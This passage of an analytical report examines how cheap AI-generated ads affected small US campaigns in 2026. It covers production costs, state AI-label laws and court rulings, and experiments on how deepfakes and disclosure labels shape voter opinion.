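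Budgets in state legislative races have a similar range. David Naffis, who runs the ad company Adwave, wrote in Campaigns & Elections that a candidate for a competitive state assembly seat might have a $200,000 budget and still be unable to justify paying for two television spots. Lindsay Krug, a school board member running for the Pennsylvania House, had spent $1,000 by March 2026, mostly on signs. She called that "an insane amount of money" in an interview for *Shapiro parodies and chatbot phone banks* (Huangpu, 2026).

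Broadcast television suits these campaigns badly even when they have some money. In the market around Washington, DC, a television ad reaches 41 state senate districts and 70 state house districts, according to Matt Royer, a strategist who writes the newsletter *By the Ballot*. If the house districts had equal audiences, a candidate in one of them would pay to reach 70 viewers for every one who lived in the district. Mail avoids this waste because a campaign can choose which voters receive it and print as few pieces as it can afford. *Navigating Political Advertising Media in 2026*, a guide from the consulting firm The Campaign Workshop, also recommends radio where many people listen, since production and airtime are both fairly cheap.

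Streaming services let a small campaign show a video to chosen households, but the campaign needs a video first. Money is only part of the problem, since a volunteer could always film the candidate on a phone for free. Somebody also has to write and edit the ad, and small campaigns are short of people. The Pipeline Fund, which supports progressive candidates, surveyed nearly 1,000 local Democratic candidates, and 49 percent said they had received only some, very little or none of the help they needed. Many wanted experienced staff and campaign managers, according to Campaigns & Elections' *How AI Could Reshape Down-Ballot Campaigns*. The 49 percent includes candidates who received "some" help, so it doesn't show how many had no professionals.

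### Five campaigns that used AI

By the fall of 2026, AI had spread well beyond the big Senate races. Lehman (2026), for instance, reported in *AI-generated campaign ads raise concerns about misleading voters ahead of elections* that several candidates for governor and the legislature in Massachusetts were using AI-generated video, audio or photos. But only a few local cases are described in much detail, and the best-documented budgets are from campaigns that made pictures.

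Krug used AI to generate her campaign photo instead of paying for a photo shoot, which she considered too expensive. This is the clearest example of AI giving a very small campaign something it would otherwise have had to buy. A New York City Council candidate also appears to have used AI to fill the backgrounds of his website, according to City & State (2025).

Brooke West joined a Deschutes County Commission race six days before the filing deadline. Her website used similar pictures, which showed her with two dogs in front of a mountain range and talking to a worker on a building site. In April 2026, a consultant working for one of her opponents, Jamie Collins, complained to the state that the pictures seemed to be AI-generated or altered and had no AI label. West has not said whether she used AI. The state opened an investigation, which was still active in July, according to *Over-the-top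 AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law* (VanderHart, 2026).

West could face a fine of up to $10,000. She had not registered a campaign committee, which Oregon doesn't require of campaigns that expect to spend $1,500 or less. If she stayed within that limit, the fine could be almost seven times her budget. She apparently had nobody to warn her about a possible violation, whereas Collins's campaign had professional help to find one, having paid the consultant's firm about $20,000 since the previous August.

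The other three campaigns made videos mocking their opponents. John Kavanagh, the Republican majority leader of the Arizona Senate, appeared as a Ghostbuster fighting his primary opponent, Robert Wallace, whom the video depicted as a "bathroom spirit". A watermark showed that the video was made with Google's Gemini, according to Arizona Capitol Times' *Arizona candidates turn to AI to generate campaign content* (2026). Kavanagh also created a website with AI pictures of Wallace, inspired by Reddit posts about psychedelics and reincarnation that Wallace had allegedly written. Wallace said he found it all hilarious.

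Kat Wall, a Republican challenging state representative Angelia Orr in Texas, posted a more elaborate parody on YouTube. It presented Orr as an ally of foreign adversaries. The ad used a cloned voice and altered footage of her, along with deepfakes of Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping. The Texas Tribune noticed that Orr's lips didn't match her words and that her teeth looked different from those in a real interview. A narrator said at the end that the ad was an AI parody. Wall's campaign said it used AI only to make points it could document, and cited its sources so viewers could check them.

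The case that went worst for the candidates who used AI was a 2025 school board race in South-Western City Schools, a suburban district near Columbus, Ohio. A week before the election, the board president, Chris Boso, and his two running mates posted a Facebook video that animated photos of their three opponents. In it, the opponents appeared to say that they didn't stand for the Pledge of Allegiance, wanted a million-percent raise for teachers and needed the votes of "crazy libs". The video included a disclosure that it was AI-generated, and Boso said it wasn't deceptive. Kelly Dillon, who appeared in it, considered it defamation and didn't rule out a lawsuit, according to WOSU's *AI-generated video sparks concerns in contentious South Western City Schools' election* (2025).

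*Dillon, Alkire and Peterson win election for three seats* (Shillcock, 2025) reported that all three opponents won and Boso lost his seat. That doesn't prove that the video backfired, because the Ohio Republican Party had mailed voters the same accusations and the district was already in a dispute with its teachers' union. But the video gave the opponents a week of sympathetic material, and its makers won no seats. Boso's slate had also received more than $15,000 from the county Republican Party and state leaders, or about $5,000 a candidate.

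None of the five campaigns appears to have disclosed what it paid for AI or how long the work took. There is also no sign that the three videos ran on television. The two campaigns with the smallest known or likely budgets used AI to make still images, whereas the popular image is of a school board candidate using it to make a television commercial.

Local party groups have also made AI videos. In February 2026, the Republican committee of Loudoun County, Virginia, released three AI-made ads attacking the state's new governor, Abigail Spanberger. Brady Smith, a Republican strategist cited in a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune, said AI had become cheap and accessible enough for such groups and down-ballot candidates to use.

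### The effect of a fixed cost

Making an ad costs the same whether 1,000 people see it or a million. Economists call this a fixed cost, and a fall in a fixed cost helps small buyers most. If a campaign has a budget B for an ad, and the production cost falls from C₀ to C₁, its spending on placement grows by this proportion:

(C₀ − C₁) / (B − C₀)

Phil Vangelakos of the Republican firm PDG told Campaigns & Elections that a traditional television producer would charge $20,000 or $30,000 for an ad that one employee could now make with AI in a few hours. Naffis puts entry-level production in the hundreds of dollars. The table uses the lower of Vangelakos's prices, $20,000, and assumes $500 for the AI-made ad.

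| Budget for one ad | Placement with a $20,000 ad | Placement with a $500 ad | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | none, too expensive to make | $4,500 | from nothing |
| $30,000 | $10,000 | $29,500 | 195% |
| $200,000 | $180,000 | $199,500 | 11% |
| $643,000 | $623,000 | $642,500 | 3% |

The last row has $623,000 for placement, the average for the AI-made ads that the Wesleyan Media Project had found by October. That campaign saves as much money as the one with $30,000, but the savings are a much smaller share of its spending.

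These increases are probably near the top of the range, because both prices come from people who sell AI-made ads. If the $30,000 campaign would otherwise have ordered a simple filmed spot for $5,000, it would gain only 18 percent more placement. If a volunteer would have filmed the candidate on a phone, the campaign would save nothing. A consultant might also charge $5,000 for the AI-made ad and keep the difference, leaving the campaign $25,000 for placement.

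Cable advertising offers some evidence that cheap production attracts small buyers. Spectrum Reach, which sells ads for the cable company Charter, used AI software from Waymark to make commercials for local businesses. Its sales from these ads rose from $11.5 million in 2022 to $27 million in 2023, with an average of $4,000 in advertising per video, according to TV Technology's *AI-Generated Ads Produce $27M in Revenue for Charter's Spectrum Reach*. A business that spends $4,000 on airtime would have little reason to pay $20,000 for the commercial. However, the figures come from the companies, and some of the businesses might have advertised anyway with a cheap filmed spot.

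Vangelakos says his firm now accepts down-ballot clients it would once have turned down, because the work takes much less time. This is the most direct testimony that AI has brought professional ad production to smaller races. He has not said how many such clients the firm has or what they pay.

### Does AI narrow the gap?

Mark Meckler, the conservative organizer, told Davis Vanguard that AI would change who can compete in elections. Mindy Romero, a political sociologist, was more cautious in Mission Local's *Uncanny ads and partisan chatbots* (2026), but she also thought AI could help a local campaign without money get its message out.

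Suppose two candidates for the same legislative seat have $200,000 and $30,000 to spend on advertising, and each makes one ad. With conventional production, the richer candidate can buy 18 times as much placement as the poorer one. With AI, the ratio falls to just under 7, and the poorer candidate's share of their combined placement rises from 5 to 13 percent. The richer candidate can still spend $170,000 more on placement, however, because AI saves both candidates the same amount.

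The result looks less favorable if the richer candidate makes three ads. Conventional production would then cost that campaign $60,000 and leave $140,000 for placement, which is $130,000 more than the poorer candidate has. With AI, the richer campaign would have $198,500 for placement, and the difference would grow to $169,000. The ratio between the two placement budgets would still fall, from 14 to about 7. Whether the difference or the ratio matters more depends on how voters respond to ads. If an ad has most of its effect the first few times people see it, the poorer candidate gains more from AI than the richer one.

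Reaching people even a few times costs money, and the cheapest packages don't buy much. Adwave advertises a service that makes ads and runs them on television and online from $30 a day, or $900 for 30 days. In the Ohio school board race, that $900 would have been spread over at least 20,000 voters. This minimum is based on Ballotpedia's *South Western City Schools, Ohio, elections (2025)*, which reports that Camile Peterson won with 11,720 votes, or 19.4 percent of the total. Each voter could choose up to three candidates for the three open seats.

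At an illustrative price of $35 per 1,000 streaming impressions, $900 buys about 26,000 impressions, or just over one per voter even if every ad reaches the right household. The $4,500 in the table would buy about six per voter, enough for a modest campaign. Naffis himself warns that small campaigns often fail because they spread too little money over too large an area.

Campaigns can avoid this cost by posting a video and hoping people share it. Jonathan Lockwood, who ran for Congress in Oregon, posted an AI video of Representative Janelle Bynum and Governor Tina Kotek menacing children in what looked like a Satanic ritual. The video had more than 300,000 views on Facebook by early July, but Lockwood had lost the Republican primary in May to Patti Adair, a county commissioner who won 60 percent of the vote. Some of the views must have come from outside the district, and some may have come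 after the primary.

Supporters can also make AI videos for a candidate. In the 2026 race for mayor of Los Angeles, Spencer Pratt's supporters made the AI videos that brought him attention, including one of him as a Batman-like hero, according to ABC7's *LA mayor's race*. Candidates for less prominent offices, such as county assessor, are unlikely to get this kind of help.

Rich campaigns also have more ways to use the technology. They can afford to show many versions of an ad to enough viewers to test them, and they can use AI to raise money. The NRSC uses it to analyze data and find new small donors, according to Axios. Parties and PACs spend money on local races too. In Montana, a PAC run by a former Republican legislator mailed digitally altered pictures of legislative candidates, including Representative Eric Albus, who was in a contested primary for the state Senate. Flathead Beacon's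 *Doctored images of legislative candidates spur complaint* (2026) covers the complaint that followed. Mailing a reply to the same voters could easily cost more than Krug's entire campaign.

If every candidate on the ballot can afford a video, voters may see so many that each one has less influence. More buyers could also raise the price of streaming slots, especially in October, when local candidates compete with Senate campaigns for the same viewers. But many local races have had no video ads, so the first candidate to run one may stand out. That advantage would shrink as opponents copied it. Attack content is especially easy to copy because, according to Axios' *AI-generated attack ads are already slopping up Mass. races* (2026), it no longer takes "campaign resources or know-how".

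A small campaign also has nobody to check what the software produces. Walt Blackman, a state representative in Arizona, posted pictures that appeared to show him meeting constituents, but the man in them didn't look like him and a shop sign read "mercnatile". A false scene of an opponent could cause much more damage, and a campaign without a lawyer is less likely to stop one from running. The University of Texas at Austin's Center for Media Engagement had earlier reported, according to a summary in Campaigns & Elections, that local campaigns were more likely than national ones to use generative AI because large campaigns feared the consequences of a mistake. But many small campaigns lacked the money and knowledge to use it well, and deepfakes in their races were more likely to go unnoticed.

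The decline of local newspapers makes this worse, because fewer reporters look into candidates and their ads. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia said in *AI high risk, high reward for low-profile campaigns* (The Alpena News, 2024) that voters who know little about local candidates could be more likely to believe fake information about them. The campaigns that gain the most from cheap deepfakes may therefore be dishonest ones running against small opponents.

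Careful candidates can reduce these risks without a lawyer. Wall's rules about labels and documentation are free to follow, and Gemini and Grok add watermarks automatically. Penalties have also been rare. By spring 2026, Oregon's elections office had received only a few complaints under its 2024 law, and none had led to a fine. This record is only partly reassuring, because the disputed pictures in West's case showed just a candidate in ordinary settings, much like Krug's photo in Pennsylvania, which has no such law.

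AI probably helps small campaigns more with making ads than with getting them seen. The gain is largest for campaigns with perhaps $5,000 to $50,000 for advertising. Campaigns with less have little money to place ads, and those with more could already afford to produce them.

### Why the evidence is thin

Most local AI-made ads leave few records, and the Wesleyan count can easily miss even a labeled Facebook video for a school board race. Reporters usually write about local ads when they are bizarre or somebody complains, so the known cases probably include too many attacks and too few routine candidate introductions. Even The Texas Tribune's review of Facebook and YouTube ads concentrated on high-profile offices.

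State spending records don't reliably show what campaigns spend on producing ads. In Oregon, a campaign like West's may not have to file anything if it spends less than $1,500. Larger campaigns report payments to consultants, but a single payment can cover advice, production and placement. The $20,000 that Collins paid a consulting firm could have bought several ads or none. A $20 monthly chatbot subscription may be too small for a campaign to list separately, and a free tool leaves no payment to report.

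Some sponsors don't identify themselves at all. The Spokesman-Review describes an attack mailer in Spokane, Washington, that apparently used AI but had no return address, AI label or notice of who paid for it. Nobody had reported the spending to the state's Public Disclosure Commission, so there would be no record of the mailer if a newspaper hadn't obtained a copy.

Researchers could better test whether more small campaigns ran video ads in 2026 than in 2022 by starting with candidates instead of ads. They could take official candidate lists from several states, draw random samples for the same offices in both years, and search Meta's Ad Library for each candidate. They could also look for YouTube ads by legislative candidates in Google's archive and for television buys in broadcast stations' political files. For streaming ads, they would need AdImpact's data or the sellers' invoices. Samples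 of about 700 candidates from each year would probably be enough to detect a rise from 10 to 15 percent in the share of candidates with a video ad.

The researchers would then have to ask the campaigns how they made their videos, because phones, cheap editing apps and the growth of streaming could have increased the number of video ads since 2022 without AI. They could send a short questionnaire about who made each ad, what it cost, which tools they used and what the campaign would have done without them. Candidates who ran no video ads should get the questionnaire too, since some may have tried AI and given up.

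## Audits of AI labels: what the rules required and what the ads carried

An AI label lets researchers and voters know that an ad used AI without having to ask the campaign. In 2026, whether a sponsor had to add one depended on the state, the office at stake and the outlet that ran the ad. By October, only about a quarter of the AI-made ads on the Wesleyan list had a label, but many of the sponsors of the rest were not legally required to add one.

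### What the states required

No federal law required an AI label in 2026, and the Federal Election Commission had declined in 2024 to write a rule on AI in campaign ads. By June 2026, 31 states had laws on election deepfakes, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count cited in *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (Stefani Langehennig, Kansas Press Association, 2026). Twenty-eight of those states required a label, while Maryland, Minnesota and Texas banned certain deepfakes even if labeled. Other counts from 2026 range from 29 states to "more than 30", probably because several legislatures passed laws that spring.

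The table compares three of these laws, based on the *Michigan Campaign Finance Act*, the passage of New York's law that 404 Media quotes, and Langehennig's account of Maryland's law.

| | Michigan | New York | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | AI generated all or a substantial part of the ad | deceptive media, if the sponsor knows it is deceptive | realistic fake that someone knowingly or recklessly makes or spreads to influence voters |
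| Notice | statement that AI generated the ad "in whole or substantially" | "This video has been manipulated" | no notice makes the ad lawful |
| Period | all year, plus limits on deceptive material for 90 days before an election | all year | all year |
| Penalty | civil fine | court order against the ad | up to $5,000, five years in prison, or both |

State rules differ most in what triggers a label. An ad made up entirely of a harmless AI-generated crowd scene needs a label in Michigan but probably not in New York, where the law covers only deceptive material. In 2026, Tennessee's legislature went further than Michigan's and passed a bill requiring a notice on any political ad made even partly with generative AI, according to the compliance firm State and Federal Communications (2026).

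Some laws apply only for a set number of days before an election. The bans in Minnesota and Texas work this way, according to Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law* (2026), and the polling site FiftyPlusOne notes that many other restrictions begin 60 or 90 days before. For the general election on November 3, those periods began on September 4 and August 5. In a state with such a law and no primary coming up, a campaign could run an unlabeled deepfake in July.

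These laws often don't cover candidates for Congress. Under Louisiana's 2026 law, a sponsor who leaves out the label and damages a candidate's reputation or deceives voters faces up to two years in prison, but the law doesn't apply to ads about federal candidates. Michigan's legislators meant their law to cover federal campaigns, but a spokesperson for the Department of State told Bridge Michigan that the state's campaign finance act excludes federal candidates from its definition of a candidate.

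### Stations and platforms

Broadcast stations may not censor a candidate's own ad, so they can't reject one for containing a deepfake of the opponent or require a label before airing it. In return, the opponent can't sue the station for defamation over the ad. State laws often exempt broadcasters too; Michigan's exempts businesses that the FCC regulates, according to the legal site FindLaw. Stations may refuse PAC ads, so they can require a label before airing them.

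Online platforms can set conditions for all advertisers. Since November 2023, Google has required labels on election ads containing synthetic material that falsely depicts real or realistic-looking people or events. Meta has had a similar rule since January 2024 for ads about elections, politics and social issues. Both companies exempt minor edits such as cropping and color correction. Advertisers declare AI content when they submit an ad. Meta then shows a notice with the ad, while Google adds the notice in some formats and leaves it to the advertiser in others.

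The platforms' rules also cover federal races, so they apply to ads that many state laws don't cover. A Senate candidate in Louisiana could run a deepfake of an opponent on local television without a label but would need one for the same video on Facebook or YouTube. Some of these labels appear beside the video rather than in it, so a researcher who watches only the file could record the ad as unlabeled.

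### What the ads carried

The share of AI-made ads with a label was 48 percent of 33 ads (about 16) in May, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026). It fell to 31 percent of 164 ads (about 51) in September and 27 percent of 220 (about 59) in October. Of the 56 ads added between the September and October counts, eight or nine had labels, or about 15 percent. The weeks between those counts fell mostly within the 60 days before the general election, when more of the state rules were in force, though some of the added ads may have aired earlier.

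The true share is probably lower than any of these figures, because the project finds some of its ads by searching for labels. Suppose sponsors made 1,000 ads with AI and labeled 100 of them. If the project found 59 of the labeled ads and 161 of the other 900, it would report that 27 percent had labels when the true share was 10 percent. News coverage could make the reported share too low, since an undisclosed deepfake is more newsworthy than a labeled one, but most unlabeled ads that use only a little AI never make the news.

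Better detection of unlabeled ads could also explain why the labeled share has fallen since May. If 10 percent of AI ads actually carried labels throughout, the published figures could still arise if labeled ads were about eight times as easy to find as unlabeled ones in May and about three times as easy in October. The decline is therefore weak evidence that sponsors became less willing to disclose.

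Unlabeled ads made up 69 percent of the ads in September but 78 percent of the spending, according to the Wesleyan Media Project. That is roughly $550,000 per unlabeled ad and $345,000 per labeled one. The exemptions for federal candidates may partly explain the gap, since Senate races attract some of the largest ad buys, but this is a guess because the project has not published the label figures by office.

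These counts don't measure how many sponsors broke a law. AI ads ran in Kansas' US Senate race and in a Missouri House race, and neither state requires disclosure (Higginbotham, 2026, *No disclosure rules for AI ads in Kansas, Missouri*). In states that do require it, an unlabeled ad may be exempt because it concerns a federal office, runs outside the period the law covers, counts as satire or uses AI only for a generic background. Langehennig makes the same point about the September figures.

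A proper audit would establish where and when each of the roughly 161 unlabeled ads ran, then check the ad against that state's law. Nobody seems to have published one. The closest substitute is reporting on individual ads.

### Two disputed ads

In a 43-second ad from Bruce Blakeman's campaign for New York governor, AI-generated versions of Kathy Hochul and Zohran Mamdani introduce themselves and walk through a sunny park. Small text discloses that Blakeman's campaign paid for the ad, but the video never mentions AI, Goldin (2026) reported for the Associated Press on September 25 in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*. The state Democratic Party had complained in August to the Board of Elections about Blakeman's AI ads. His campaign did not immediately respond to the AP.

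In May, Blakeman posted a video that showed Hochul and Mamdani in the style of the cartoon *South Park*. His campaign denied breaking the law but added an AI notice after City & State (2026) asked about the video. In July, he called his AI ads humorous, while Hochul's spokesman called them "straight up lying", according to ABC7 New York's *Bruce Blakeman faces backlash for AI political ads* (2026).

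New York exempts parody and satire, according to Newsday. Few viewers would mistake a *South Park* cartoon for real footage. The park video is a harder case because it looks at first like an ordinary ad, though its script makes the joke fairly plain. The complaint also asked the board to stop the campaign from drawing public matching funds while it broke the rules, which would hurt the campaign far more than adding a line of text.

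Michigan Values PAC ran a cable ad attacking Bridget Brink, a Democrat running for the US House. The PAC spent $365,000 on cable ads in three markets, and a Lansing resident complained that it had used AI without the required label, according to News From The States. Brink's campaign identified the resident as a supporter. Even if the PAC did use AI, the complaint could fail under the state's interpretation of its law because Brink was seeking a federal office. Michigan officials told Bridge Michigan that they had received only one complaint about a missing AI label since the law took effect in 2024.

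### Court rulings that ad makers have to follow

The best-known case is *Kohls v. Bonta*. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parody videos, challenged a 2024 California law against deceptive election deepfakes, and a federal judge blocked most of it that October. According to an NCSL slide presentation, the judge accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections but found the law too broad. The law allowed parody only with a label in letters as large as the largest text on the screen, and the judge found that such a label would have filled the whole screen in Kohls's video.

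Courts have since overturned the California law and a similar one in Hawaii because the laws did not exempt satire, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. A separate California rule still requires political committees to add the words "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence", according to WashU Law's *Political Media*.

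A Montana ruling in September 2026 directly affected ads in that fall's legislative races. Judge Susan Watters barred the state from enforcing its AI law against Dan Bartel and his PAC, which had mailed altered pictures of candidates during the primary and planned more ads for the general election (Lutey, 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*). The order protected only Bartel and his PAC, so another group could still have been prosecuted for mailing the same picture that month.

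Kiowa County Press reported that one of the mailers showed a state representative in front of a gas station where fuel cost an "arm" and a "leg". The mailer drew a complaint even though the prices were obviously a joke. Just before the court hearing in August, Montana's regulator conceded that the PAC's mailers were protected satire, according to a press release from the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (HLLI), which represented Bartel. By then the PAC had faced the complaints for months.

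### The arguments for and against labels

Supporters of labels worry most about a convincing fake that comes out just before an election. The *Tracker* of these laws kept by Public Citizen, an advocacy group that helped write several of them, warns that a deepfake could appear days or hours before the vote, with no time to debunk it. A label would reach viewers along with the fake, and it restricts speech less than a ban. Janet Ellis, the state senator who sponsored Montana's law, told KTVQ that the law doesn't stop anyone from publishing a deepfake and "just requires disclosure".

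Matthew Bierlein, a Republican legislator who co-sponsored Michigan's law, credits it with keeping the state's AI ads fairly tame. He told Michigan Public (2026) that one video, in which fake Republicans make puns on a candidate's name, could easily have been a realistic fake with damaging statements. He may be right, but campaigns could also have chosen jokes because they attract attention or because a realistic fake risks a defamation suit. Comparing Michigan's ads with those in similar states without a label law would test his claim better.

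Opponents object that a compulsory label makes a speaker deliver the government's message. HLLI's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* adds that vague standards invite politically motivated enforcement. The gas station complaint supports that worry, since someone used a law about deception against an obvious joke. Exempting satire helps, but a regulator must then decide what counts as satire, and a dishonest sponsor can claim to have been joking.

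A label also doesn't show whether an ad is true. An ad with an AI-generated James Talarico reading posts he really wrote would need the same notice as one in which he confesses to a crime he didn't commit, while a misleading ad edited from real footage would need none. Tennessee's rule makes this problem worse because, read literally, it could cover an ad with a single AI-generated handshake or even a script that began in ChatGPT. More than half of the consultants in the Campaigns & Elections survey used AI to draft copy, so such a rule could put the same notice on a large share of all ads, and voters would soon stop noticing it.

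Narrower rules like New York's avoid this by covering only deceptive material. But they require the sponsor to admit to deception, which gives the sponsor a strong reason to argue that the ad is satire or that the law doesn't apply.

### What a label costs

An editor can add the label text in a few minutes for a campaign working in one state. The text has to fit every frame shape, and in Colorado and Washington the sponsor must also put a tag in the file's metadata, the hidden information stored with a video. Exporting or uploading a file can strip metadata, so someone should check each finished version.

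Radio ads lose more time to labels. New York requires a spoken notice at both the beginning and the end, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Saying "This audio has been manipulated" twice takes up ten of the roughly 75 words in a 30-second script, or about four seconds.

A group that runs the same ad in several states may need several wordings of the AI notice. Twelve versions of the ad, each made with four different notices, become 48 files, unless the group crowds more than one notice onto the screen. A national standard would remove this extra work. *The AI Election Ad Surge* (Greenwood, 2026) presents such a standard as necessary for the 2026 midterms.

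Legal advice probably costs more than editing. If a lawyer charges $400 an hour and needs two hours to decide whether an ad requires a label, the bill is $800, more than the $500 that a small campaign might pay for the AI-made ad itself. The campaign could skip the lawyer and label every ad, but the main drawback would then be political. Adam Kuckuk of NCSL told Vermont legislators that a label may hurt the campaign that uses it (Kuckuk, 2025).

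## Polls and experiments: whether cheaper and more numerous ads persuade

### What voters say about AI in campaigns

In October 2026, the foundation of the consultants' association AAPC published a survey of 1,568 likely voters. Ninety-five percent said it was unacceptable for a campaign to use an AI-made video to show an opponent saying things they never said. Eighty-four percent said the same of an AI-generated voice that sounds like the campaign's own candidate (Greenwood 2026, *Voters Aren't Comfortable With the Most Public-Facing Uses of AI In Politics*). Disclosing the AI lowered these figures only slightly, to 93 and 80 percent. Fewer objected to AI-written fundraising emails and texts, which 51 percent called unacceptable without disclosure and 46 percent with it.

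Other polls also found wide disapproval. Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026) found that 73.7 percent of 1,000 Americans surveyed in June wanted campaigns always to disclose AI use in their messages, and that a plurality would penalize candidates who used it. In a Scripps News and Talker Research poll, 43 percent of voters believed AI ads had fooled them during the campaign (Rafferty, *43% of voters say they’ve been fooled by AI ads this campaign*, 2026). That number is hard to interpret because people who are still fooled can't report it, and people who mistake a real ad for an AI-made one will wrongly report being fooled.

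Julie Sweet of the AAPC told Greenwood that a campaign's goal is still to get to "50 percent plus one". Stated disapproval of AI-made ads doesn't show whether they help a campaign reach that goal. The pollsters pointed out the AI to their respondents, while nearly three-quarters of the AI-made ads on the Wesleyan list had no label. A voter who objects to an ad may already have opposed its sponsor, or may vote for the sponsor anyway. An attack ad can also lower opinions of both candidates but still help its sponsor if it hurts the target more.

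Because of the question's wording, the 95 percent were judging a false statement as well as the use of AI, and many would presumably object if a campaign hired an impersonator to make the same statement. The question also doesn't clearly cover ads like the one in which an AI-generated James Talarico read the real Talarico's posts.

Experiments can test whether disapproval of AI hurts the parties that use it. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2026) reports three preregistered studies with more than 7,600 Americans. Respondents disliked AI in campaigns, especially deceptive uses, but their opinion of a party that used AI to deceive did not fall significantly. They did become more willing to support strict regulation of AI. The studies described AI use to respondents rather than showing them ads over a whole campaign, so they may have missed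 a penalty that builds gradually. Still, the results give campaigns little reason to expect that voters will punish them.

### AI-made ads against human-made ads

Two studies published in 2026 compared commercial ads made by AI with ads made by people, and they reached opposite results. In one, the market research firm Ipsos and two faculty members at Syracuse University's Newhouse School started with existing ads for ten brands, including Cheerios, Fiat and Visa. All ten ads dated from before 2021, so they were made without generative AI. The researchers gave AI the same brief for each brand and had it do everything from the concept to the finished spot. They then tested the 20 ads on 3,000 US respondents.

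Syracuse University's *Newhouse Research Finds AI Ads Fall Short on Sales Impact* (2026) reports that human-made ads scored an average of 11 points above the benchmark on Ipsos's measure of likely short-term sales, while AI-made ads averaged 5 points below it. Viewers could hardly tell the two kinds apart. Thirteen percent of those who saw an AI-made ad were at least somewhat confident that AI had made it, as were 13 percent of those who saw a human-made ad.

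The other study used a live Instagram campaign for an outdoor-activities company. Remi Daviet and Yohei Nishimura had AI generate background images, checked them against the brand's standards and used test results to search for the images that drew the most clicks. The AI images averaged a click rate of 0.98 percent, compared with 0.65 percent for a professional designer's, according to INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026).

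Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers chose the ads. Daviet and Nishimura's system searched many images for those likely to get clicks, but the designer's batch did not go through the same search. The AI images chosen this way beat the designer's click rate by 0.33 points. Daviet and Nishimura also tested AI images optimized only for looks, which had a click rate of 0.78 percent and beat the designer's by only 0.13 points. The Ipsos study probably favored the human-made ads, since large brands had already approved and used them.

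The two studies also differed in task and outcome. The Instagram study tested background images, which are much easier to make than the complete commercials in the Ipsos study. The AI in the Ipsos study did worst when the brief called for storytelling or emotion. Ipsos predicted sales from viewers' responses, while the Instagram study counted clicks. In a follow-up 18 months later, the AI images had a click rate of 3.38 percent, compared with 3.24 percent for the company's own designs. By the usual rule for click tests, each set of images would need about 260,000 impressions to establish a difference that small.

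Neither study tested a political ad. A click on an ad for a hiking trip may lead straight to a booking, but a campaign needs a vote, perhaps weeks later, from someone who has also seen the other side's ads. If the Ipsos pattern holds in politics, AI-generated ads should work better when they make a simple charge about a voting record than when they tell a candidate's life story.

AI video may not be the most effective use of the technology. *The Promise of AI-Generated Video Designs for Survey Experiments in International Relations*, a July 2026 preprint, tested an AI-generated video against long text with AI images, long text alone and a short written scenario. The video performed less well than the researchers had expected. They were studying foreign policy and aimed to improve surveys rather than win votes.

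### Deepfakes that viewers don't believe

A deepfake can damage a politician's reputation even if viewers recognize it as fake. Michael Hameleers and colleagues showed this in an experiment with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands (Petrova, 2026, *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*). Some participants watched a genuine political address. Others watched a deepfake in which Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathize with the Capitol rioters, or in which the Dutch politician Sybrand Buma gave an extreme anti-immigrant speech.

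Participants found the deepfakes much less believable than the real speeches, but their opinions of Pelosi and Buma still fell. A fact-check shown right after the video made people believe it even less but did not restore their opinions of the politicians. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios (*Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*, 2026) that negative emotions can remain after a viewer recognizes an ad as synthetic. That would explain how an ad clearly labeled as AI could still work.

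The damage had mostly faded by the end of the experiment, which lasted about five days. Seeing the video a second time increased the damage among American participants, so a campaign that repeated a deepfake in the last week might keep some of the effect until election day. But the largest drop was among the politicians' own supporters, who usually still vote for a candidate they think a little less of.

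The researchers ran this experiment in 2021 with voice actors and slightly flawed video, so today's deepfakes may be more convincing. But they compared the deepfakes with ordinary speeches, not with the conventional attack ads a campaign would otherwise run, so the experiment can't show that a deepfake does more damage than a narrator reading the same accusation over a photograph.

### What a label does to an ad

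Some experiments suggest that an AI label on a political ad hurts the candidate who ran the ad. In 2024, Scott Brennen and colleagues at New York University showed about 1,000 people ads for fictional candidates, as Brennen explained in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). When an attack ad had a label, viewers turned against its sponsor rather than its target, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*.

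The AAPC Foundation later tested the effect of the label separately from that of the AI. It made two versions of an ad for a fictional mayoral candidate from the same script, one with an AI-generated voice and facial expressions. It showed each version with and without a notice that AI had "manipulated or generated" the ad. Viewers recorded their reactions from moment to moment. Approval dropped sharply when the notice appeared, even on the version without AI, as Campaigns & Elections reported in *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*.

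Viewers were reacting to the notice, which used the harsh word "manipulated." Many missed it when it was in small type, so campaigns that must use a label could limit the damage by keeping it small. A drop when the notice appears may also have faded by the end of the ad, long before the election. The foundation belongs to an industry that would like fewer labeling rules, but showing the label on an ad made without AI was a good test.

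In an experiment, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues gave about 1,500 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy, labeling some as written by AI and others as written by a person. Nearly 95 percent of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how much people changed their minds. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* summarizes the study. The result differs from Brennen's, perhaps because the messages were text with no candidate to blame and no face that might look fake.

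Research on commercial ads is divided too. MediaScience tested four kinds of AI label on video ads and found no decline on any measure of performance, according to TV Technology's *Study: AI Labeling Does Not Hurt Video Ad Performance*. MediaCat's *AI disclosure* reports research in which disclosure lowered click rates by 2.23 percentage points. Click rates in the Instagram campaign started below 1 percent, so a drop that large must come from a setting where people click far more often, and it can't be applied to ordinary online ads.

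A label is therefore likely to hurt a campaign most when it appears in large type on an attack ad and its wording suggests deception. It may have no effect on a policy message.

### Tailored messages

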